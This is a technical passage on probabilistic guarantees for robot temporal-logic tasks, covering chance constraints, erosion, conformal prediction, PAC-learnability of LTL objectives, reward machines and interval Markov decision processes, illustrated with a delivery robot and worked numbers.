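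The figure of 90 per cent assumes that the error at each instant is independent of the errors before it. Real errors tend to persist. A robot that is 30 cm too far left now will probably still be too far left a tenth of a second later. In the extreme case, the robot has one random offset for the whole run, and the chance of a fall on path A is only 2.3 per cent. If the offset lasts for ten instants and is then redrawn, the robot has ten independent chances to fall instead of 100, and the chance of a fall is 21 per cent. For Gaussian errors with no negative correlations, the chance lies between 2.3 and 90 per cent.

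Persistent error has the opposite effect on "eventually". If a robot has an even chance of being close enough to a charging plate at each of ten instants, it makes contact at least once with probability 0.999 when the errors are independent, but only 0.5 when they come from a single fixed offset. So neither independence nor a fixed offset is the cautious assumption for every formula.

### A probability on each predicate

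One solution is to put a probability into each predicate, as in P(x ≥ 0) ≥ 0.95, which is called a chance constraint. Two variants of STL, stochastic signal temporal logic (StSTL) and stochastic temporal logic (StTL), use chance constraints as atomic formulas. If the error is Gaussian with a known standard deviation, the constraint is equivalent to requiring the planned path to stay at least 1.645 standard deviations inside the boundary. The designer can then use planning methods for noise-free systems. However, the designer must know the distribution of the state at every moment, and the multiplier is too small if the error has heavier tails than a Gaussian.

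As with the PCTL docking requirement, a probability bound inside "always" does not guarantee the same bound for the whole formula. Path A meets the 0.95 bound at every instant, but if the errors are independent, the robot has only a 0.10 probability of staying on the platform throughout.

Other operators behave differently:

- If two requirements each hold with probability 0.95, both hold together with probability at least 0.90.
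- If the robot is at the dock at some particular instant with probability 0.95, then it reaches the dock with probability at least 0.95. The converse fails, since a robot that arrives at an unpredictable time and leaves at once may have a small chance of being there at any given instant.
- A robot that is equally likely to pass to the left or to the right of a pillar satisfies "left or right" for certain, although neither side has a probability above one half.

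The designer can bound the probability of violating the whole formula by dividing the permitted risk among its parts. *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for the task of reaching a goal while avoiding an obstacle. It assigns half the risk to the goal and half to the obstacle, then splits the obstacle's half equally among all the instants. The total stays within the permitted risk because the probability that at least one part fails is at most the sum of their separate probabilities of failure (the union bound), however the errors are correlated.

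On the platform, a total risk of 5 per cent over 100 instants allows 0.05 per cent at each, which requires a margin of 3.29 standard deviations. That is 1.65 m on path A, which fails, and 0.33 m on path B, which passes. But the method can be much too strict. If the error on path A were one fixed offset, a margin of 0.82 m would be enough, and the planned 1 m would pass. Checking the same stretch at 1,000 instants instead of 100 raises the requirement to 1.95 m, although the robot moves as before. In continuous time there are infinitely many instants, so each one's share of the risk is zero and no finite margin is enough.

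### Averages and tails of the robustness value

A designer can also keep the robustness value and study how it varies from run to run. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) cites earlier work that trained learning agents either to maximise the probability of satisfying an STL formula or to maximise its expected robustness. These goals can conflict. Suppose one policy has robustness 1 in every run, while another has robustness 6 in 40 per cent of runs and −1 in the rest. The second has the higher average robustness, 1.8, but violates the formula in 60 per cent of runs.

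For this reason, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, maximise the probability of satisfaction and use expected robustness only as an extra measure when evaluating a policy. They translate the formula into an automaton with a clock and add the automaton's state and clock readings to what the agent observes, much like the product construction for LTL. They still take margins into account by treating each predicate as if a random disturbance might change whether it holds. In effect, they assume a distribution for the noise and use it to turn a margin into a probability, so a narrow success earns less than a comfortable one.

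Risk measures, common in finance, describe the bad end of the distribution instead of its average. The 5 per cent quantile is the robustness value that only 5 per cent of runs fall below. If it is positive, at most 5 per cent of runs violate the formula, so a bound on the quantile is a form of threshold satisfaction. Over the 100 independent instants, the quantile is about −0.64 m on path A and 0.17 m on path B, so it ranks the two paths correctly.

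The conditional value at risk is the average robustness of the worst 5 per cent of runs, and it takes account of how bad the violations are. If two robots each leave their lane in 2 per cent of runs, one by a centimetre and the other by two metres, they have the same probability of violation but can have very different conditional values at risk. This is useful if larger violations do more harm. But because the size of a violation counts, the choice between plain and squared distance can change which policy looks best, even though it has no effect on the probability of violation. The measure also depends on the rarest runs, which are the hardest to estimate, since 100 trials provide only five runs in the worst 5 per cent.

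### Tightening the formula

Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2024), in *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems*, proposed a way to replace a probabilistic check with a deterministic one when the only requirement is to stay in a safe set. They shrink the safe set by enough to absorb the noise, then check that a noise-free version of the system stays inside what is left. In 2025 Ma and colleagues extended this idea, called erosion, to STL formulas:

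1. Pair each random run with the noise-free run that has the same starting state and inputs.
2. Calculate a distance r such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the two runs stay within r of each other at every step.
3. Shrink the region of every predicate by r, which makes goals smaller and obstacles larger.
4. Check with an existing tool that the noise-free system satisfies the tightened formula.

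If it does, the random system satisfies the original formula with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof starts with the predicates. As long as the random run stays within r of its partner, each predicate holds for the random run whenever its tightened version holds for the partner. "And", "or", "always", "eventually" and "until" all preserve this relation. "Not" would reverse it, so the formula is first rewritten without negations, by reversing the inequality in a predicate where necessary.

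All the predicates rely on the noise staying within r, so the risk need not be divided among them. A formula with twenty predicates needs no larger r than a formula with two. The calculation of r still divides the risk among time steps, but this has little effect on r, which grows only with the square root of the logarithm of T/δ, where T is the number of steps. With 100 steps, cutting δ from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent increases r by at most 22 per cent.

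The method assumes that the noise has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, that the formula has a finite horizon, and that the designer has a bound on how fast two nearby states can move apart in one step (a Lipschitz constant). If the dynamics neither spread nor shrink the gap between two states, r grows with the square root of the number of steps, because random pushes partly cancel. A worst-case analysis allows every push to go in the same direction, so its distance is proportional to the number of steps and is ten times as large after 100 steps. The square-root figure isn't safe if the pushes are correlated, as in a steady side wind. The union bound over time steps doesn't correct this, because the error is in the bound for each step. A steady wind belongs in the model's separate term for bounded disturbances of unknown distribution.

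Ma and colleagues tried the method on two simulated vehicles, with a required probability of 99.99 per cent. The first, a point mass, had to avoid an obstacle, reach a goal and stay there for ten steps. The second, a unicycle, had to pass through one goal before entering another, with an obstacle in between. Both passed the tightened check, and all 100,000 simulated random runs of each satisfied the original formula. If the true violation rate had been 0.01 per cent, about ten of those runs should have failed, so the method was probably stricter than necessary. For the unicycle, r was 0.63, while worst-case analysis gave 6.91, which was large enough to shrink both goal regions to nothing. The unicycle's guarantee is weakened, however, because they estimated its Lipschitz constant by sampling, which can miss the states where it is largest.

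In 2026 Ma and colleagues adapted erosion to planning in continuous time, where the union bound over instants is no use. They bound the deviation over the whole run at once, and add a feedback controller that keeps pulling the robot back towards its planned path, since otherwise the deviations accumulate and r becomes too large for any plan to pass. They tested it on four simulated systems with a permitted risk of 0.1 per cent:

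| System | Plan without tightening | Replanning at every step, no tightening | Tightened formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.2% | 21.8% | 100% |
| Car | 2.6% | 22.4% | 100% |
| Planar aircraft | 34.6% | 9.0% | 100% |
| Quadrotor | 50.0% | 77.6% | 100% |

The percentages are the shares of noisy runs that satisfied the formula. Every plan in the first column satisfies it when there is no noise. Because the planner minimises control effort, it favours paths that cut corners around obstacles, and a path that touches an obstacle's edge has no margin for noise. The table is good evidence that a deterministic check alone is not enough, and that replanning doesn't make up for it. It is weaker evidence for this particular method, because neither alternative allows for noise. Ma and colleagues compared the required margin with those of two methods that do allow for noise, but only on a linear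 system, where their margin was smaller when the time steps were fine.

They also ran two tasks on a four-legged robot, 50 times each, and every run succeeded. That could plausibly happen for either task even with a true success rate of 95 per cent, so these trials can't confirm a figure like 99.9 per cent. The theorem covers every moment, but the planner checks the formula only at fixed times, 0.05 or 0.1 seconds apart in the simulations, so a path could in principle hit an obstacle between checks.

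Failing the tightened check does not prove that a system is unsafe. Erosion works best when the noise makes the robot wobble around a single planned path. If a door is open half the time and the robot takes another route when it is closed, no narrow tube contains both routes, and r must be so large that erosion leaves little of the goal. The Markov models of the earlier sections suit such choices better.

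### Calibrating on recorded runs

Conformal prediction uses recorded runs to estimate how wrong a predictor tends to be, without a model of the noise. Suppose a monitor observes a robot partway through its task, predicts the rest of the run and computes the predicted robustness. The designer has 99 recorded runs that were not used to train the predictor. The designer subtracts the actual robustness from the predicted robustness for each run, sorts the 99 differences and takes the 95th smallest, say 0.3 m. If the next run comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, its difference is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it is at most 0.3 m with probability at least 0.95. When the monitor predicts a robustness of 0.4 m, the designer can therefore put the actual value at 0.1 m or more.

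Each run contributes one number, so correlation within a run does not invalidate the guarantee, but the runs must be independent, or at least interchangeable. The 95 per cent figure is an average over all runs, including those where the monitor predicts a violation. If the monitor reports "safe" in only a tenth of runs, all the errors could occur in those runs, so up to half of its "safe" reports could be wrong.

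*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives two versions of such a monitor. The first calibrates the robustness of the whole formula and is more accurate. The second works from the individual predicates, so an operator can see which part of the task is at risk of being violated.

Zhao and colleagues are mainly concerned that engineers usually record runs in a simulator, while the deployed system behaves differently. In one example, the recorded runs come from a normal drone swarm, but the deployed swarm contains a drone that deliberately ignores the control strategy. Ordinary conformal prediction gives no guarantee in that case. They restore one by assuming a limit on the statistical distance between the two distributions of runs. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between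 the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If it is 0.1, a 95 per cent guarantee in the simulator may fall to 85 per cent in deployment. To keep 95 per cent at a distance of 0.03, the designer has to calibrate for 98 per cent, which requires a larger allowance for error. At a distance of 0.05 or more, no finite allowance can guarantee 95 per cent.

The method also assumes that anything that can happen in deployment has a nonzero probability in the simulator, which excludes any kind of failure that the simulator's programmers didn't think of. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that engineers often don't know the distance in advance and have to choose a value for it. If the true distance is larger than their value, the stated probability no longer holds.

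## Unending tasks and what can be learned from finitely many trials

The calculations so far all started from known transition probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't have these. It tries actions, observes where they lead, and picks a policy based on what it has seen. The delivery robot would try both routes a number of times and then choose one. If its task has a deadline, the designer can work out in advance how many tries are enough. Without a deadline, no number of tries is enough for every building the robot might be in.

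### PAC guarantees

No learner can be certain of finding the best policy, because a run of bad luck can make that policy look worse than another. The usual guarantee is weaker and depends on an error ε and a failure probability δ that the designer picks. A learner is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it returns a policy whose chance of success is within ε of the best.

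The learner must also keep to a number of trials that the designer can calculate beforehand. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) lets this number depend on ε, δ, the formula, and the number of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them.

Estimating a single probability meets this standard. About 18,400 attempts are enough to estimate the long route's success rate to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, whatever the true rate is. If a task lasts a fixed number of steps, small errors in the estimates add up to only a small error in the chance of success, so a PAC guarantee is possible there too.

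Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula has a PAC guarantee if and only if you can always tell within some fixed number of steps whether a run satisfies it. "No collision in the next 100 steps" and ¬c U≤3 g, the delivery task with three attempts, both meet this condition. G ¬c and the patrol formulas do not. The plain delivery task ¬c U g also fails it, because a robot that is still at the start after a million attempts may still arrive later.

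### Two lifts that look the same

The proof uses two tiny MDPs, which we can picture as lifts with two buttons each. In lift A, button 1 takes the robot to the goal floor with a small probability p, and button 2 takes it to the basement with the same probability. Otherwise, a press does nothing. In lift B the buttons are swapped. The robot can't leave the goal floor or the basement once it gets there, and its task is F goal.

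A robot that knows which lift it is in can press the correct button until the lift moves, and succeed with probability 1. If it always presses the other button, it never succeeds. For any policy, the chances of success in the two lifts add up to 1, because whichever button finally moves the lift is correct in exactly one of them. A policy that is nearly optimal in lift A therefore almost never succeeds in lift B.

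Only a press that moves the lift tells the robot which one it is in. The chance of seeing at least one such press in N trials is at most

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a billion, a million trials have about a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing which lift the robot is in. Otherwise the robot has to guess, so in at least one of the lifts its chance of learning the right policy is barely above a half. To succeed with probability 1 − δ in both lifts, it needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) trials, which is 2.3 billion when δ is 0.05. Even ten billion trials would be too few if p were one in a trillion. The theorem also covers learners that can start a trial in any state.

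A deadline removes the difficulty. If the robot has only a million presses in which to reach the goal, the correct button succeeds with probability 0.001 and the wrong one with probability 0, so a wrong guess lowers its chance of success by only 0.001. The rare transition matters only because "eventually" sets no time limit.

### From one formula to all of them

The same argument works for every formula without a fixed horizon. Each has a trace that ends in a loop, and however many times a run has gone round that loop, it could still leave and change whether the formula is satisfied. For F goal, a run that has been waiting in the lift could still reach the goal and satisfy the formula. For G ¬c, a run that has been safe so far could still end in a collision and violate it. A robot satisfies its patrol formula by going between two docks forever, but after any number of rounds it could still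 park for good and violate the formula.

Yang and colleagues find such a loop and the way out of it in the formula's deterministic Rabin automaton. They label the states of the two MDPs so that one of the rare transitions leads to traces that satisfy the formula and the other leads to traces that violate it. Any learner for that formula would therefore have to tell the two MDPs apart.

Rajeev Alur and colleagues proved a weaker theorem in the same year, that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety specifications. Yang and colleagues point out that this shows only that at least one safety formula has no PAC guarantee, and a designer might hope to avoid that formula. Their own theorem applies to each formula separately, so rewording an unending task as another unending task can't provide a PAC guarantee.

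### What the experiments add

Yang and colleagues also tested 15 learning algorithms, each pairing one of five ways of turning an LTL task into rewards with one of three standard learning methods. One test used the two-button problem, with p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. Another used a grid world whose squares sometimes hold the agent in place. They trained many times in each setting and measured how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best.

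In the two-button problem, every p gave an S-shaped curve that rose to 1 as the number of samples grew, and a smaller p moved the curve to the right. Yang and colleagues say the number of samples needed grows exponentially as p shrinks, which seems too strong because their own lower bound is roughly proportional to 1/p. For a 90 per cent chance of a good policy, that bound rises from 16 samples at p = 0.1 to about 1,600 at p = 0.001.

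The curves show that these algorithms did learn the task, but in practice someone who doesn't know p can't tell which curve applies, and so can't tell when to stop training. No experiment could show that every possible algorithm fails, and the theorem's proof doesn't rely on one.

### Why a small error can matter so much

Littman and colleagues trace the problem to the failure of the simulation lemma, a standard result about learning from rewards. According to the lemma, for any ε there is some smaller ε′ such that, if every probability in the model is within ε′ of the truth, the model's best policy performs within ε of the best possible in the real environment.

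LTL tasks can break this rule. In the earlier example of an agent that must stay in a good state g forever, success has probability 1 if the loop probability is exactly 1, and probability 0 if it is 0.999. Suppose the agent tries an action a million times and never leaves g. It can conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the chance of leaving is below about three in a million. A chance that small lowers the probability of success by at most about 0.3 per cent over 1,000 steps, but over an endless run any nonzero chance of leaving lowers it from 1 to 0.

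Qualitative answers stay correct even if the probabilities are wrong, but only if the designer knows which transitions are possible. Someone who wrote the system may know this, but an agent that learns by trial and error knows only which transitions have happened so far. A transition it hasn't seen may be impossible or just rare.

The graph would be enough to tell the two lifts apart, since only one button can lead to the goal. But suppose that either button can lead to either floor, and that when the lift moves, it goes to the goal nine times in ten with one button and one time in ten with the other. Swapping the buttons then leaves the graph unchanged. The graph still shows that no policy succeeds with probability 1, but the robot has to see the lift move several times to learn which button is better.

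Testing a trained policy runs into the same limit. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) compares learning methods on tasks with and without an end. For unending tasks, it records how often the agent breaks a safety rule, and how often it visits accepting states in the runs where it doesn't, rather than counting any run as a success. On a grid of letters, three methods broke a safety rule in at most 10 per cent of runs on finite tasks. On an unending task, where each visit to one letter triggers a further requirement, they did so in 47, 21 and 1 per cent of runs. The formulas also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having no end. Because the visit counts leave out every run with a violation, a method can have a high average even if nearly half its runs break the rule.

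### Fixed horizons and honest error bars

The simplest way to recover a guarantee is to give the task a deadline. Yang and colleagues prove that this works. They form the product of the environment and an automaton for the formula, and give a reward of 1 for reaching the accepting state before the deadline. An existing PAC algorithm can then learn the policy. The algorithm's sample bound contains the third and fourth powers of the horizon (the number of steps allowed), so a horizon ten times as long raises the bound at least a thousandfold.

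A deadline also changes the task. A robot that must avoid collisions for 1,000 steps can hit a wall on step 1,001 without violating its specification. The delivery robot's best policy with three attempts collided about six times as often as its best policy with no limit, because it had to hurry at the end. Ideally the deadline comes from the job itself, such as the length of a shift. If the designer picks it only to make learning possible, the robot may learn unwanted behaviour.

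Another approach keeps the unbounded task but does not promise a particular ε in advance. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger published such an algorithm in 2019 for goals that a run can reach in finite time. It runs for as long as the user allows, then returns a policy and the ε it can guarantee. For a lift that has not moved yet, that ε could be 1, which is no guarantee, but the user at least learns that the data are not good enough.

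### Operators that expire at random

Littman and colleagues designed geometric LTL so that an agent can learn tasks written in it from finitely many trials. Each temporal operator applies only for a window of random length. After each step, the window stays open with probability μ. The average window is 1/(1 − μ) steps, which is 10 when μ is 0.9. "Eventually g" now means that g happens before the window closes, and "always g" means that g holds until it closes.

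Take the task of staying in g, with loop probability p, and let V be the probability of success. While the agent is in g, the window closes with probability 1 − μ and the agent succeeds. Otherwise the task continues, and the agent remains in g with probability p, where its chance of success is V again:

V = (1 − μ) + μpV, so V = (1 − μ)/(1 − μp)

(The paper prints the denominator as 1 − μ + p. This must be a slip, because with μ = 0.9 it would give an agent that never leaves g a success probability of only 0.09.)

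| Loop probability p | Ordinary "always" | μ = 0.9 | μ = 0.99 | μ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0 | 0.991 | 0.910 | 0.500 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.917 | 0.503 | 0.091 |

V now changes continuously with p instead of jumping from 1 to 0. Near p = 1, an error in p changes V by up to μ/(1 − μ) times the error, which is 9 times for μ = 0.9 and 999 times for μ = 0.999. The closer the formula comes to ordinary "always", the more precisely the agent has to know p.

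Random windows have an advantage over fixed deadlines because the agent doesn't need to count steps. In one example, an agent on a 25-square grid must reach red without touching blue, and then reach green. The product of the grid and the formula has only 98 states. Under the best policy, the agent walks around a blue wall to reach red, then straight through the wall to reach green, because the ban on blue ends at red.

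But the random window can also change which policy is best. Suppose the delivery robot's "until" may expire after each failed attempt. With μ = 0.9, the short route succeeds with probability 0.90/(1 − 0.08 × 0.9), or 0.970, and the long route with probability 0.50/(1 − 0.499 × 0.9), or 0.908. The robot should now take the short route, although the long one is better for the ordinary formula. The long route is better here only if μ is above 0.978, which means an average window of more than 45 attempts. This threshold depends on each route's outcome probabilities, which the robot is still trying to learn.

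### Rewards with a memory

Most learning algorithms maximise a reward, so a designer has to turn the formula into a reward. A reward on states alone can fail, as in the earlier example where the first action always passes through a bad state and the second traps the agent in one with probability p. A penalty grows with each bad step, even though a single one is enough to fail the task. With a discount of 0.8 per step, being trapped forever counts as 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, or 5 bad steps. The second action therefore leads to 5p bad steps on average and the first to one, so when p is above 0.2 any penalty counts against the second action, which is the better choice. At p = 0.3, the designer could get the right choice only by giving the agent a reward of more than 0.48 for each bad step. Littman and colleagues reject this because it rewards the agent for bumping into things.

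The formula ¬b U g avoids the problem because its automaton remembers whether the agent has failed. The designer can give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, but only if the automaton has not yet entered its failed state. The first action then earns nothing, and the second earns something whenever p is below 1. (Littman and colleagues name the first action as the one that their formula selects, but they evidently mean the second.)

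This is the idea behind reward machines, which attach rewards to the moves of an automaton. Memory doesn't remove the effect of discounting, however. If each failed attempt multiplies the delivery robot's eventual reward by a factor γ, the calculation is the same as for a random window with μ = γ. The short route has the higher expected discounted reward unless γ is above 0.978. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) cites a general result by Alur and colleagues that no translation from "reach the goal" into discounted rewards always preserves optimal policies, or even nearly optimal ones.

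Unending tasks need a more elaborate scheme, such as the one Bozkurt and others published in 2020, which uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata. At each accepting state, the agent receives a reward of 1 − γ₁ and discounts later rewards by γ₁. At every other state it receives no reward and discounts by γ₂. With γ₁ = 0.99 and γ₂ = 0.9999, a patrol that starts in an accepting state and returns to one every tenth step scores about 0.92, even though it satisfies the formula with probability 1. As the discount factors approach 1, the policy with the highest score also becomes the one most likely to satisfy the formula. Some discount factors below 1 already produce this policy, but Yang and colleagues note that they depend on the transition probabilities.

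Designers can also get the translation wrong. Yang and colleagues recount in their 2023 paper on continuous objectives that Sadigh and others proposed one of the first such reward schemes, based on Rabin automata, in 2014, and that Hahn and others found counterexamples to it five years later.

### Objectives that fade with time

The 2023 paper gives a general test for whether a PAC guarantee is possible. An objective here is any rule that gives each infinite run a score. It is uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Every uniformly continuous objective has a PAC guarantee.

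An LTL formula gives a run a score of 0 or 1, so two scores that differ by less than 1 must be equal. The formula is therefore uniformly continuous only if, for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine its score, which is the same condition as in the 2021 theorem. Discounted rewards are uniformly continuous because late rewards add little to the score. If each step earns at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, everything after about the first 920 steps adds less than 0.01. With a factor of 0.999, it takes about 11,500 steps.

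The proof cuts off every run at step H and treats each possible history up to that point as a separate state, so that an algorithm for fixed-length tasks can be used. In practice, a program must be able to find H, which is possible if the objective is computable, meaning that a program can calculate a run's score to any accuracy by reading enough of the run. Reward machines, geometric LTL and Bozkurt's scheme are all computable at fixed parameter values. Computability is sufficient for a PAC guarantee but not necessary, since Yang and colleagues also give an objective that is not computable and still has one.

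"PAC-learnable" is a weaker claim here than it was in 2021, because the later definition doesn't require the number of samples to be polynomial. The theorem shows that a finite bound on the number of samples exists before learning starts, but the bound from this proof could be far too large to use. Even three states and two actions give about 60 million possible ten-step histories. The theorem is useful in practice for checking new objectives, because a designer can test the scoring rule without analysing any environment or algorithm.

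### Assuming a smallest probability

A designer can keep ordinary LTL by making an assumption about the environment, most commonly that every nonzero transition probability is at least a known value p_min. If a transition is possible, the chance that the robot tries the action n times without seeing it is then at most (1 − p_min)^n. With p_min = 0.001, the robot needs about 4,600 attempts without a collision to rule out collisions with 99 per cent confidence. With p_min at one in a million, it needs about 4.6 million.

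The conclusion is reliable only if the assumption is correct. Suppose the designer sets p_min at 0.01, so that 459 attempts are enough, but the long route has a collision rate of 0.001. The robot then has a 63 per cent chance of completing all 459 attempts without a collision. If it does, it will conclude that the long route can never cause a collision and that repeating the delivery forever satisfies G ¬c with probability 1, when the true probability is 0.

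The assumption is easy to justify for a protocol whose only randomness comes from fair coin tosses in its code, but not for a robot's wheels. Other researchers assume that the designer knows how long the environment takes to reach a steady state, or how far the agent typically is from the goal, but these are also hard to know before learning starts. A prior distribution over the transition probabilities, as in Bayesian learning, is a softer assumption of the same kind.

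### Guarantees in the limit

Palasamudram and colleagues avoid assuming a value for p_min by guessing smaller and smaller ones. Their algorithm is for reachability, the task of reaching a set of goal states, and other researchers have shown how to convert LTL tasks to this form. It works in stages. At stage k:

1. It guesses that the smallest transition probability is 1/2^k, and sets both ε and δ to 1/2^k.
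2. It runs enough simulations to learn a partial model that would be accurate enough if the guess were right.
3. It computes lower and upper bounds on the best probability of success, and returns a policy.

Eventually the guess falls below the true minimum, and from then on each stage has a valid PAC guarantee. The algorithm considers only deterministic policies without memory. There are finitely many of these, so there is a gap between the best policy and the next best. Eventually ε falls below this gap, and then a policy within ε of the best must be the best. The failure probabilities 1/2^k have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages return a wrong policy.

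For the delivery robot, the smallest transition probability is 0.001 and the gap between the routes is about 0.02. The guarantee therefore holds from stage 10, where the guess is 1/1,024, which is below both values. From then on, the chance that even one stage returns the wrong route is at most 0.2 per cent.

This is stronger than earlier guarantees of the same type. Le and others proved in 2024 that a learner for LTL can get arbitrarily close to the best value in the limit by using discount factors that approach 1, but it may never settle on optimal policies. The regret bound that Majumdar and others proved in 2025 also allows infinitely many non-optimal policies.

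The number of simulations can be enormous, however, because the proof uses a cautious lower bound on the chance of seeing the rarest transition in one simulation. The robot has only three states and two routes, but if it explores at random a tenth of the time, this bound is about one in nine trillion at stage 10. Palasamudram and colleagues made the algorithm more practical and tested the modified version on nine standard benchmarks, ten times each. In the median benchmark, the policies reached their final quality at stage 2. In the benchmark described in detail, the bounds began to converge only around stage 16.

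Good policies appeared encouragingly quickly in these results, but the researchers could recognise them because they already knew the right answers. (In one benchmark the best probability is given as 0, so every policy is optimal.) At stage 2 the algorithm assumes that the smallest probability is 1/4, and the theorem's guarantee holds only if that assumption is correct.

A user can't tell when the guarantee begins, because that depends on the unknown probabilities. Narrow bounds don't show that it has begun, because they rely on the algorithm's current guess. In the lift example where p is one in a billion, the theorem applies only from stage 30. If the lift has not moved by the end of an early stage, the algorithm treats the ground floor as a trap and sets both bounds to 0, although the correct button leads to the goal with probability 1.

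## Unknown probabilities, hidden states and adversaries

In the model, the delivery robot completes its task with probability 0.998. A real robot will match that probability only if its collision rate on the long route is 0.001, its sensors show it where it is, and nobody interferes with it. If one of these assumptions is doubtful, the designer can weaken it and calculate what the robot can still achieve.

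### Intervals for transition probabilities

Suppose the rate of 0.001 comes from a trial in which the robot attempted the long route 1,000 times and collided once. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion, gives a 95 per cent interval from about 0.00003 to 0.0056. If each attempt reaches the goal with probability 0.5 and ends in a collision with probability c, the robot completes its task with probability 0.5/(0.5 + c). This probability ranges from 0.989 to 0.99995 for collision rates in the interval. A requirement of 0.995 allows a collision rate of up to 0.0025. The estimate of 0.001 is well below that limit, but the interval also contains rates above the limit, so the trial has not shown that the robot meets the requirement.

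An interval MDP gives each transition a lower and an upper bound instead of a single probability. It represents every MDP whose transition probabilities lie within the bounds and add up to 1 for each action. A robust MDP is more general and allows any set of possible transition probabilities, such as a list of three candidate models. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) describe both as a game in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. The agent picks an action, and then "nature" picks, from the permitted set, the probabilities that are worst for the agent. A designer can use this game to find the worst case without believing that the world is hostile.

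The trial leaves the other two probabilities on the long route uncertain as well, and the worst case is a valid bound only if all the intervals are correct at once. The method in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) therefore divides the permitted error equally among the transitions. With three outcomes and a total error of 5 per cent, each interval may be wrong 1.67 per cent of the time, which makes the intervals slightly wider:

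| Outcome of an attempt | Count in 1,000 | Interval | Nature's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 1 | 0.00001 to 0.0068 | 0.0068 |
| Back at the start | 499 | 0.461 to 0.537 | 0.531 |
| Goal | 500 | 0.462 to 0.538 | 0.462 |

Suilen and colleagues give a short algorithm for nature's choice:

1. Give every outcome its lower bound. Here that leaves a probability of 0.077 to hand out.
2. Sort the outcomes from worst to best for the agent.
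3. Raise the worst outcome to its upper bound, then the next worst, until nothing is left.

The collision gets 0.0068 and the return to the start gets the rest, so the goal stays at its lower bound. Robust value iteration repeats this step for every state and action, picks the action with the best worst case in each state, and continues until the values settle. For the long route, they settle at 0.985. According to *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026), a value calculated this way is, with the chosen confidence, a lower bound on the policy's real performance. This holds if the trials were independent and the building hasn't changed since.

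Reversing the order in step 2 gives the best case, about 0.99998. The data support the requirement if the worst case is above the required probability, and count against it if the best case is below that probability. If the required probability is between the two, as 0.995 is, the designer needs more trials.

Nature might have to keep to one choice for the whole run, or it might choose again every time the robot returns to a state. Suilen and colleagues explain that this makes no difference to the worst case for simple goals in an interval MDP, provided neither side uses memory.

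### Intervals that include zero

For a temporal task, a program can combine an interval MDP with an automaton much as it would an ordinary MDP. The automaton adds no uncertainty, so the bounds carry over to the product. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, extend this method to all LTL tasks and find that the difficulty depends on whether any interval runs from zero to a positive number. They call a model without such intervals stable. A stable model has the same graph whichever probabilities nature chooses, so the program can search for end components as usual, with the same automata. Only the final step, maximising the probability of reaching an accepting component, has to account for nature's choices.

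In an unstable model, nature can remove a transition and bring it back later, which can defeat an automaton that guesses. Suppose a door opens at each step with a probability between 0 and 0.1, and closes again one step later. Every trace satisfies the formula

G F open ∨ F G ¬open

because the door either opens infinitely often or eventually stays closed. An automaton for this formula might guess at some point which half is true and then check the guess. In an ordinary MDP this works, because the door's chance of opening is a fixed number and the guess can depend on whether it is zero. In the interval model, nature can wait for the guess. If the guess is that the door will stay closed, nature lets it open, and if the guess is that the door will keep opening, nature sets the probability to 0 from then on. The product then gives probability 0 to a formula that can't be false. Bahmani and colleagues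 show that unstable models require automata that are "good for games", whose guesses can be made correctly from the past alone, against any opponent. Deterministic automata always qualify.

The usual last step fails in unstable models too. In one of their examples, the agent can guarantee a 2/3 probability of success, but only a 1/3 probability of reaching a state from which success is certain. Nature can keep the agent away from such a state forever, but only by letting the agent complete the task another way.

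Bahmani and colleagues tested their algorithms for stable models on drone and space shuttle examples with up to 14.9 million transitions. They argue that models learned from data are naturally stable, because every transition the agent has observed gets a positive probability. This argument doesn't cover transitions the agent hasn't observed. If a robot completes 1,000 attempts without a collision, the 95 per cent interval for the collision rate runs from 0 to 0.0037, and the lower bound of zero makes the model unstable. A designer who knows which transitions are possible can replace the zero with a very small positive number, as *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* suggests.

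### Errors from simplifying the model

Some of the uncertainty comes from the designer's approximations. A robot's position is continuous, so a program usually replaces it with a finite grid, whose positions and probabilities are both slightly wrong. Small errors at each step can add up, so earlier methods of this type worked in practice only for tasks with a time limit. In *Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic Systems*, Haesaert and Soudjani (2018) build both errors into each step of the calculation and obtain lower and upper bounds for co-safe tasks without a deadline.

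A simplified version for the delivery robot shows why the errors need not add up to much. Suppose the grid's probabilities may be off by 0.001 on each attempt, and let V be the lower bound on success:

V = 0.5 + 0.499V − 0.001, so V = 0.499/0.501, or about 0.996

The robot may make any number of attempts, but it makes only about two on average, so it loses about 0.002 in total.

### Averaging over the unknown

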